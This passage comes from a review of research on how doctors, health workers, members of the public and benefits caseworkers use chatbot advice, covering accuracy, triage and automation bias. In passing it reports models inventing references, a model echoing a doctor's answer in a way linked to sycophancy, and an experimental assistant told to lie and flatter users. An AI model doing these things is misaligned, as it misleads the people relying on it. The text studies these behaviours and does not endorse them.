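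Many patients were beyond what these workers normally handle. Outside the study, the worker would have referred the patient to a physician in 77% of visits, and the physicians considered 24% of patients in the correctly randomized sample seriously ill. Abaluck and colleagues say that workers in understaffed public clinics do see such patients. That makes the sample relevant to those clinics, but the LLM might do better with the simpler cases that make up most of a health worker's day.

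In the World Bank version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That conclusion is fair for the tool they tested, but broad for a study of two private clinics in one city, using a model that is now two years old. The workers also got only one round of written feedback and couldn't ask the LLM follow-up questions. Because the physicians provided all the care, the study has no patient outcomes that could settle the disagreement over blood pressure.

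## Doctors working through written cases with a chatbot

In Kano, two sets of doctors disagreed about which plan was better for the same patient. Written cases avoid some of this difficulty, because every participant gets the same facts and graders work from a scoring guide that experts prepared beforehand. Researchers can also give doctors wrong advice on purpose, which would be unethical with a real patient.

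### The 2024 diagnosis trial

The best-known trial of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) recruited 50 American doctors, about half of them still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six cases using their usual reference sites and web searches. Half the doctors could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, but they got no training in prompting it.

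For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the chatbot. The scale has 19 points:

- 3 for plausible diagnoses
- 12 for the findings for and against them
- 2 for the final diagnosis
- 2 for the next steps

UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* gives median scores of 76.3% (14.5 points) with the chatbot and 73.7% (14 points) without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The chatbot may have helped with the final diagnosis, where the odds of an answer that was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with it (interval 0.9 to 4.0).

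GPT-4 alone had a median score above 92%. The researchers gave it each full case with all the questions, using a zero-shot prompt (one with no worked examples) that they had refined over several rounds. They ran it three times on each case, so the median comes from only 18 answers. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, but the interval ran from 2 to 30.

Doctors with access to the model did much worse than the model alone. Goh and colleagues suggest that their own prompt was better than the doctors', and that hospitals could train doctors or build good prompts into the software. Doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. The trial tested none of these explanations.

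The scoring may also have contributed to the model's lead of about 3.5 points over the unaided doctors. Findings for and against the diagnoses make up 12 of the 19 points. A chatbot can list them in seconds, while a doctor with about nine minutes per case may leave out things they know. The model could therefore have gained its entire lead without making a better diagnosis.

### The trial on management decisions

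In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested doctors on decisions that often have no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung might order an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans if the patient has a short life expectancy. In the trial, 46 doctors were given GPT-4 and another 46 used their usual resources.

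For each of the five cases, a panel of five experts agreed on a scoring guide that covered a wide range of reasonable answers. Scores are percentages of all the available points, so 40% isn't a failing mark.

| | Diagnosis trial (median score) | Management trial (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 73.7% | 35.7% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | Above 92% | 43.7% |
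| Adjusted effect of access on score | +2 points (−4 to 8) | +6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Adjusted effect on time per case | −82 seconds (−195 to 31) | +119 seconds (17 to 221) |

Chatbots may help doctors with diagnosis as well as management. The management trial also contained some diagnostic questions, and on those the assisted doctors scored 12.1 points higher than the unaided doctors (3.1 to 21.0). The assisted doctors also needed a smaller improvement to match GPT-4 in this trial. GPT-4 alone scored only eight points above the unaided doctors, and that difference could be due to chance.

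The scoring rewarded long answers because it gave credit for good suggestions and took nothing off for bad ones. In an invented example with 50 points available, one doctor makes 20 suggestions, of which 18 are good, and scores 36%. A second doctor, using a chatbot, makes 32 suggestions, of which 21 are good, and scores 42%. The second doctor scores higher even though about a third of the suggestions are bad. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that length alone might explain the better scores.

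The assisted doctors may also have scored higher because they spent longer on each case, 13.4 minutes compared with 11.5 for the others. Both groups earned just over three percentage points per minute. The researchers suggest that using the chatbot made doctors pause and consider the patient's circumstances. If so, a reminder to take a second look might have had some of the same effect, but neither group received one.

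They also suspect that RLHF played a part, since human raters favour empathetic answers and doctors who used GPT-4 often paid more attention to the patient's situation. This is speculation, because the trial used only the finished model. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) notes that the task, the available information, the scoring and the way doctors used the model could each explain why the two trials had different results. The trials differed in too many ways to separate these explanations.

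### Who should give an opinion first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the six cases and the 19-point scale from the diagnosis trial to test a version of GPT-4 customized only through its instructions. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system was designed to compare the doctor's opinion with the model's and comment on each diagnosis.

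Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% without the model. The two orders didn't clearly differ overall (3 points, interval −1.7 to 7.6), but doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group of doctors who used it.

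The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later got a second opinion. As in Kano, some of their improvement may have come just from looking at the cases again.

Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for getting a better result than the 2024 trial, since the model alone scored about the same in both. That is plausible, but no group used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. The participants also had more experience with chatbots than the 2024 doctors, and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case. Either of these alone might explain the better result.

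On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second opinion raised the doctor's score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Eight of the improved scores went from zero to full marks, while 11 of the 12 lower scores fell by only one point out of four. These results are encouraging, though a lost point could still mean a worse decision for a patient.

The second opinions weren't fully independent. The researchers told the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both together. They checked 29 cases from each group, all based on two of the six written cases. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't.

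A model that copies a doctor's answer can mislead, because doctors may take agreement as confirmation. In an invented example, a doctor is right 70% of the time and a model 85%, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in five. When they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. If the model instead copies the doctor in half of all cases, their shared answer is right only 81% of the time. Software could avoid much of the problem by sending the model the case alone and showing it the doctor's answer only after it has given its own.

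Everett and colleagues connect the copying with sycophancy and RLHF. The link is possible, but they didn't test a model without RLHF, which might do the same because any language model's answer depends on the text it receives.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is one cause of overreliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this bias with 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

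The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
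|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If these figures cover all six cases and the altered advice affected only the three cases in which it appeared, the reasoning score in those three fell by about 28 points. The average also includes doctors who never consulted the advice, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

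The trial had no unaided group, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice. It doesn't show how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than they would have done alone. In the opening worked example, people are right 85% of the time when the advice is right, 50% when they work alone and 20% when the advice is wrong. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 65 points lower than with right advice, but only 30 points lower than when they work alone.

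Every doctor in the trial had 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show how much the training helped, only that it didn't make them immune to wrong advice. The trial also can't show how often such harm would happen in practice, because a real system wouldn't normally give seriously wrong advice in half of all cases.

### Trials with newer models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a similar experiment with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 trained doctors. This time both groups got deliberate errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

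Doctors with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues suggest that the warnings are a scalable way to preserve clinical judgment. The result is promising, and the warnings are more useful than a general instruction to be careful because the colours point to particular recommendations. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

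Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. They are not especially likely to repeat a wrong diagnosis that a researcher inserted, but if ChatGPT gets a difficult case wrong, they may get it wrong too and show the doctor a green light. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would be a better test.

Because the researchers inserted the errors, the trial provides little evidence on whether newer models give better advice. Even if the advice were much better, people would still sometimes fail to use it. In the opening example, if people follow the advice as often as before, raising the adviser's accuracy from 90% to 98% raises assisted accuracy only from 78.5% to 83.7%. The main concern therefore remains, though the newer evidence suggests that software design can reduce it.

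### Doctors' ratings of answers to their own questions

Developers and hospitals often ask doctors whether they find a chatbot's answers useful. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, tested how informative such ratings are. At an Israeli hospital, five doctors asked a chatbot about treatment dilemmas from their own patients, but didn't use the answers in care.

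In the first stage, the doctors themselves put 25 dilemmas to three systems: GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and OpenEvidence, a tool made for health care. They then rated the answers, knowing which system had produced each one. In the second stage, they submitted 25 new dilemmas and rated four answers to each without knowing the source. Researchers had produced three of the answers with the same systems and written the fourth after a manual literature search.

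The median rating for the systems' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90). The dilemmas and the person using the system also changed between stages, so this doesn't show that knowing the source has no effect. With only five raters, the study could also easily miss differences between doctors in general.

The references give a stronger reason to doubt the ratings. About 65% of o1's references didn't exist, while OpenEvidence invented none, yet the doctors weren't noticeably more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across the systems, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to reference quality. The doctors did rate the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, so their ratings weren't meaningless, but the overall scores didn't clearly differ.

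Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest that this may reflect automation bias. A simpler explanation is that the doctors didn't look up the references, perhaps because they weren't going to act on the answers. The study didn't assess whether the medical advice was correct, and an answer with an invented reference can still be right, but a doctor couldn't use that reference to check it. If developers used such ratings for RLHF, training would do little to discourage invented references.

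Favourable opinions were common in the other studies too. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 95% of doctors in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, and at least 96% said its recommendations increased their confidence. The health workers in Kano were similarly positive, although the on-site physicians saw little improvement.

### What written cases leave out

A written case gives the doctor information that someone else has already gathered. In a clinic, the doctor has to decide what to ask and examine, and may never learn the fact that settles the diagnosis. The written format probably helps the chatbot more than the doctor, since the chatbot has only the text to work from. Everett and colleagues add that language models are often trained on text that includes similar cases, although these six cases had never been public.

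For the diagnosis trial, Goh and colleagues selected six cases from 105, leaving out simple cases and extremely rare diseases. Everett and colleagues used the same six, so the two trials together involved 120 doctors but only six cases. A chatbot that does well on difficult cases might still cause unnecessary worry and testing among the many clinic patients with minor illnesses.

The scores don't fully reflect that harm. An inappropriate next step earns no points on the diagnosis scale, but it doesn't lower the rest of the score. For a patient, it could mean an invasive test or a long wait.

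*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomized study in a setting closer to practice. A voice-based system makes suggestions during a simulated consultation, while the doctor is still gathering information. The researchers conclude that the tool's value may depend on how its suggestions fit into the doctor's reasoning as well as on the model's ability. They also report a sign of overreliance, which may be harder to avoid when a suggestion arrives before the doctor has finished asking questions.

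## Members of the public asking chatbots for advice

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice usually have no professional to check their decision about whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or rest at home. In late 2024, Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well people make that decision with a chatbot's help.

### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever. They revised each one until they agreed which of five responses was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

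Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose one of the five options and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering). Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each group provided 600 responses.

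| | Models alone | People using them | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | At most about 48% |
| Chose the right place to seek care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No clear difference from chatbot users |

The 48% figure is calculated from the published odds ratio. Across all four groups, participants were right about where to seek care 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

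The scoring explains some of the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it named one relevant condition, and wrong conditions were not penalized. A model could therefore score higher by listing many conditions, while participants named only 1.33 on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, which still did better than the chatbot users. The control group also had a good free health website, and chatbots might compare better in a country without one.

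People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, although they had been no better at choosing where to seek care and worse at identifying the condition.

### Where the information went missing

In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 69% of the time on average, far less often than when they received the whole scenario. Participants then left the condition out of many of their final answers, and this second drop was larger than the first.

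Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

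The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a minor detail in the user's message, such as the words "Saudi Arabia". Two others began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In one conversation, the model told someone in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Even when a model mentioned the right condition, the user often didn't pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. In users' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were relevant, which is little better than choosing at random from the model's suggestions.

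The brain bleed scenario, in which GPT-4o gave two participants opposite advice, shows how much one detail can matter. The patient is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The text also describes his degree course and general health, so participants have to decide what is worth mentioning. Both participants mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. The model presumably advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down.

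A sudden headache is a classic warning sign of a brain bleed. Without the sudden start, the symptoms look more like a migraine, so the two messages differed more than they seem to. But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario, so the advice to lie down was unsafe even for the shorter message. Asking how the headache began could have revealed the missing detail.

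Some users corrected the chatbot's mistakes. In a scenario about kidney stone pain, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user guided it to the right answer.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

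An exam question, like the written cases given to doctors, already contains the relevant facts, and nobody has to understand the model's answer and act on it. The exam therefore leaves out the two steps where the Oxford participants lost information.

Simulated patients did much better than the real participants, although testing with them seems closer to real use. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models. These simulated patients chose the right place to seek care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

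The simulated patients' scores also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. The scores were only weakly related to people's choices about care, and unrelated to whether people named a relevant condition. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right place to seek care or all ten chose the wrong one. A language model playing a patient probably passes on the facts more completely and consistently than a person does, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

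### Are the results out of date?

The three models are now more than two years old, and a current model would probably do better on the medical questions. Bean and colleagues accept this, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

This objection has some force for the choice of where to seek care, because the old models were right only 56% of the time even when they had the whole scenario. It is weaker for naming a condition, because the models were already right 95% of the time on their own, so better medical knowledge could add at most five percentage points. A newer model would have to help in other ways, by asking about missing symptoms and making its main recommendation hard to overlook.

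Chatbots give better advice in recent benchmarks, but these benchmarks don't test them with patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three newer models on questions about breathing problems. It counts under-triage (recommending less urgent care than the patient needs) separately from over-triage (recommending more urgent care than the patient needs).

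| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all responses | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Over-triage, all responses | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk cases only | 8% | 16% | 22% |

Under-triage was more common in the high-risk cases, where it does the most damage. Each model gave only 50 responses to these cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

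OpenAI launched its consumer service ChatGPT Health in January 2026. One of its stated purposes is to recommend how urgently someone should see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the service on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. The service had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

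- Under-triage: in clear emergencies, 33 of 64 responses (52%) recommended a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of the emergency department.
- Over-triage: when the patient could safely stay at home, 83 of 128 responses (65%) recommended seeing a doctor, mostly at a routine appointment. None recommended the emergency department.

The 52% comes from only four cases about two conditions. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In an additional test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, the service missed none in 128 responses. Adding those responses would lower the rate to 17%. Both figures depend on which cases the researchers chose, so neither is the rate for emergencies in general.

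The over-triage rate was 34% when the case included measurements such as blood tests and vital signs, and 95% when it didn't. People at home rarely have test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

When more than one level of care was reasonable, reassurance from friends or family made the service more likely to change its recommendation, from 3.3% of responses to 13.3%. Only about half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable.

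The service's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, was more worrying. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a specific method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms. It appeared in none when the researchers added normal blood test results, even though such results don't make the patient safer.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the 52% reflects the format of the test as well as the quality of the advice. The original prompt demanded a single letter and prohibited clarifying questions. They gave the 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording and the form of the answer. These are the results for the four emergency cases:

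| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter only | 20.8% |

Two language models assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels. Among the answers to the patients' messages, they put all those scored as under-triage in the 24–48 hour category, although these answers typically advised seeing someone the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the answers typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Across all 60 cases, about 10% of the free-text scores were under-triage and 12% were over-triage.

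In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered answer, but in all 25 when it answered freely. So neither format is always safer, and results from a single format can't show how a model would behave in ordinary use.

The critics are right that the 52% figure is not robust, but they didn't test ChatGPT Health, and the doctor who judged sampled answers to be safe was one of the researchers. Advice that depends on a reading also requires the patient to take the reading and remember what to do next. The Oxford participants often lost part of what a chatbot told them, so telling patients to go to the emergency department "if" something happens may not protect them as well as telling them to go.

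About 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question, but neither team's test let the patient reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests with prepared answers to follow-up questions, which would show whether a model asks the right ones. Testing whether people understand the advice would still require real users.

A chatbot's stated confidence may not help users notice a mistake either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were high, including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. In the Oxford trial, one participant gave the chatbot's apparent confidence as a reason for following its advice.

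### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people who use the same chatbot repeatedly learn when to ignore it. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, one at a time, and could change their answers.

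The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The main measure was how often participants switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

The first two experiments, with 251 students in total, used a final question on which the participant had little confidence.

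| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Feedback here means that participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to whether they followed it. Most people who got feedback still followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, because participants were so unsure of these answers.

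The third experiment made it harder for the assistant to sway participants. The final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always supported the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have either a conversation or a one-line hint that gave an answer with no argument.

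| Form of advice | Gave up the right answer, assistant previously always right | Gave up the right answer, assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of people gave up a right answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Chance would account for only about 3%. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the assistant with the worse record.

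The arguments probably explain much of the difference between conversations and hints, but the labels may have contributed. The instructions described the hint as a message from "an experimental AI assistant", which sounds less trustworthy than the "advisor" people in the conversation group expected to talk to.

People were somewhat harder to mislead when they were more confident. Combining suitable questions from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the assistant would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% confident, compared with 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. People who were unsure were about as easy to move towards a wrong answer as towards a right one. This is a problem for health advice, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

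In the fourth experiment, all participants got feedback and talked to either GPT-5 or another person. Across all five questions, participants agreed with the model 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the final question, a good record made people more likely to accept the model's answer. They accepted it 90% of the time if the model had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

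Participants were more likely to agree if the assistant opened by flattering them, a tactic close to sycophancy. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement.

Ordinary chatbots don't usually defend wrong answers deliberately, so these percentages don't measure how often medical advice causes harm. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students answering puzzles with nothing at stake, and people might be more careful about their own health. But half of the students learned the right answer within minutes, which patients often can't do. Someone who follows bad advice about a headache and feels better the next morning will probably conclude that the advice was good.

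## Benefits caseworkers and court reviewers

Many people who can't tell whether they qualify for food assistance go to a caseworker at a local nonprofit. In the United States, these caseworkers often help clients with a dozen or more programmes, so they can hardly be experts in all of them. Government eligibility workers, not these caseworkers, decide who qualifies. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbot suggestions help caseworkers answer correctly, and how much this depends on the chatbot's accuracy.

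### A test built from real errors

The researchers used federal records to identify errors that agencies often made in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4 drafted multiple-choice questions about these errors. Auditors who check SNAP cases for two states then revised the questions, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. The benchmark has 770 questions about California's version of the programme, each with four or five options.

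Every question comes with a card of five facts about an imaginary client. In 25 of the questions, the right answer depends on those facts. For example, a client over 60 who receives Social Security can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger client with no legal disability can't.

Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in the Los Angeles area each answered 45 questions. They had about four years of experience on average. The researchers asked them not to use Google or a chatbot. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions, while the other 94 saw one with every question.

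The researchers took the simulated chatbot's suggestions from answers they had collected in advance from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. For each question, they and the auditors chose the most helpful right answer and, if the models had given any wrong answers, the most plausible of those. By choosing which to show, the researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%. The results therefore stay useful as models improve, because they depend on how often the advice is right, not on which model wrote it. The wrong suggestions were mistakes a model had actually made, unlike the errors that researchers planted in the trials with doctors.

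### Accuracy at each level of advice

Unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right. This is low for experienced staff, but the researchers chose difficult questions, and caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily work.

Some of the ten accuracy levels had only five or six caseworkers, so Gosciak and colleagues report average scores for three groups of levels. They also fitted a straight line to everyone's scores, which gives an estimate for each level.

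| Accuracy of suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score of the group | Estimate from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 21 | 8 | 57.1% | 52% |
| 60% | 18 | 5 | 57.1% | 56% |
| 67% | 15 | 6 | 57.1% | 59% |
| 73% | 12 | 7 | 57.1% | 63% |
| 80% | 9 | 6 | 73.2% | 67% |
| 87% | 6 | 5 | 73.2% | 71% |
| 93% | 3 | 6 | 73.2% | 74% |
| 96% | 2 | 17 | 76.3% | 76% |
| 98% | 1 | 15 | 76.3% | 77% |
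| 100% | 0 | 19 | 76.3% | 78% |

Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, because caseworkers alone were right less than half the time. With the most accurate chatbots, caseworkers gained 27 points but still scored more than 20 points below the accuracy of the chatbots' suggestions. The gap was widest on hard questions. When every suggestion on those questions was right, caseworkers scored 65%, up from 22% unaided, but they would have scored 100% by accepting every suggestion.

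The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and say that caseworkers' accuracy starts to lag when the chatbot's reaches about 80%. The shortfall is clear, but the levelling-off is less certain. Caseworkers gained about 0.7 points for each extra point of chatbot accuracy between the lowest and middle groups, and about 0.3 between the middle and highest. The middle group had only 17 people, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The straight line also fits the scores slightly better than the three group averages do.

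The formula in the opening worked example also predicts a straight line if people follow right and wrong advice at fixed rates. Caseworkers' accuracy then rises more slowly than the chatbot's, so the gap between them widens as the chatbot improves, even though the line doesn't bend. If caseworkers' accuracy really is flat when the chatbot is highly accurate, an organisation has little reason to pay for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time instead of 85%. If the line is straight, the better chatbot would still add nearly six percentage points to caseworkers' accuracy.

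### Wrong suggestions on easy questions

The models produced usable wrong answers to only 35 of the experiment's questions. The next table compares caseworkers' accuracy on those 35, with difficulty based on the unaided group's accuracy.

| Questions | Unaided | With a wrong suggestion | With a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
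| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% |

On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by 60%, which the paper describes as about two-thirds. Most caseworkers would have answered these questions correctly on their own, so this is where wrong suggestions could lower accuracy most. On hard questions, fewer caseworkers would have been right without help, so wrong suggestions could do little damage and correct ones could raise accuracy a lot.

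Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the fall. About 37% of participants failed a difficult attention check in the middle of the test, but among those who passed it, accuracy on easy questions fell even further, from 78.7% to 23.9%. The size of the fall is uncertain because it was measured on four questions. The researchers also sorted the questions by the unaided group's results, so some may count as easy partly because that group got lucky on them.

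The caseworkers were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. By the formula in the opening example, their scores on the 35 questions are about what we would expect if they followed 56% of right suggestions and 51% of wrong ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They said they used about 70% of the suggestions, and they didn't clearly agree more often with the better chatbots. Participants in the experiments with a consistently wrong assistant showed a similar pattern when nobody told them the right answers.

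Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy especially sharply when the answer depended on the client's circumstances. Caseworkers got 33.1% of those questions right unaided but 6.9% with a wrong suggestion. Each test had only four such questions, but the result suggests that caseworkers may accept a plausible general rule without checking that it fits the client.

Gosciak and colleagues believe caseworkers didn't use some good advice because they didn't trust the chatbot enough. That may be part of the reason, but the researchers didn't test this explanation, and the participants weren't especially distrustful. On average, participants thought about 76% of the suggestions were right, and three-quarters of participants called the suggestions very or extremely helpful. A caseworker who is right half the time and believes the chatbot is right three-quarters of the time would do best to accept its answer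 unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Perhaps many caseworkers thought they had such a reason, or felt they ought to use their own judgment on some questions.

The suggestions didn't save time either. The median time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without. Caseworkers didn't have to write a prompt, so a real chatbot could be slower to use.

### Fourteen weeks in real offices

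The experiment grew out of a working chatbot from Nava, a company that builds technology for public services. The chatbot retrieves passages from approved sources, links to them, and is designed to say when a question is outside its scope. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County.

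About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, and they sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time and was higher at sites that process new clients quickly than at those that work with the same clients for months. The heaviest users tended to be at sites where staff took an active part in training, managers kept encouraging use and colleagues helped each other.

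Caseworkers may have made little use of the chatbot partly because they didn't often need help. In the survey for the randomized experiment, about half the participants said a question stumped them no more than a couple of times a month. A third of them had also taken part in the pilot. The 45-question test therefore focuses on the situations where a chatbot can help most, which may be fairly rare in an ordinary week.

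Opinions were mixed. About 40% of respondents were enthusiastic enough to count as "promoters". The overall satisfaction score of 11 is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of critics, which implies that about 29% were critics. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short summary of the same evaluation, states that the tool reduced the effort of learning the rules. Chen and colleagues call that evidence promising but inconclusive, because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey.

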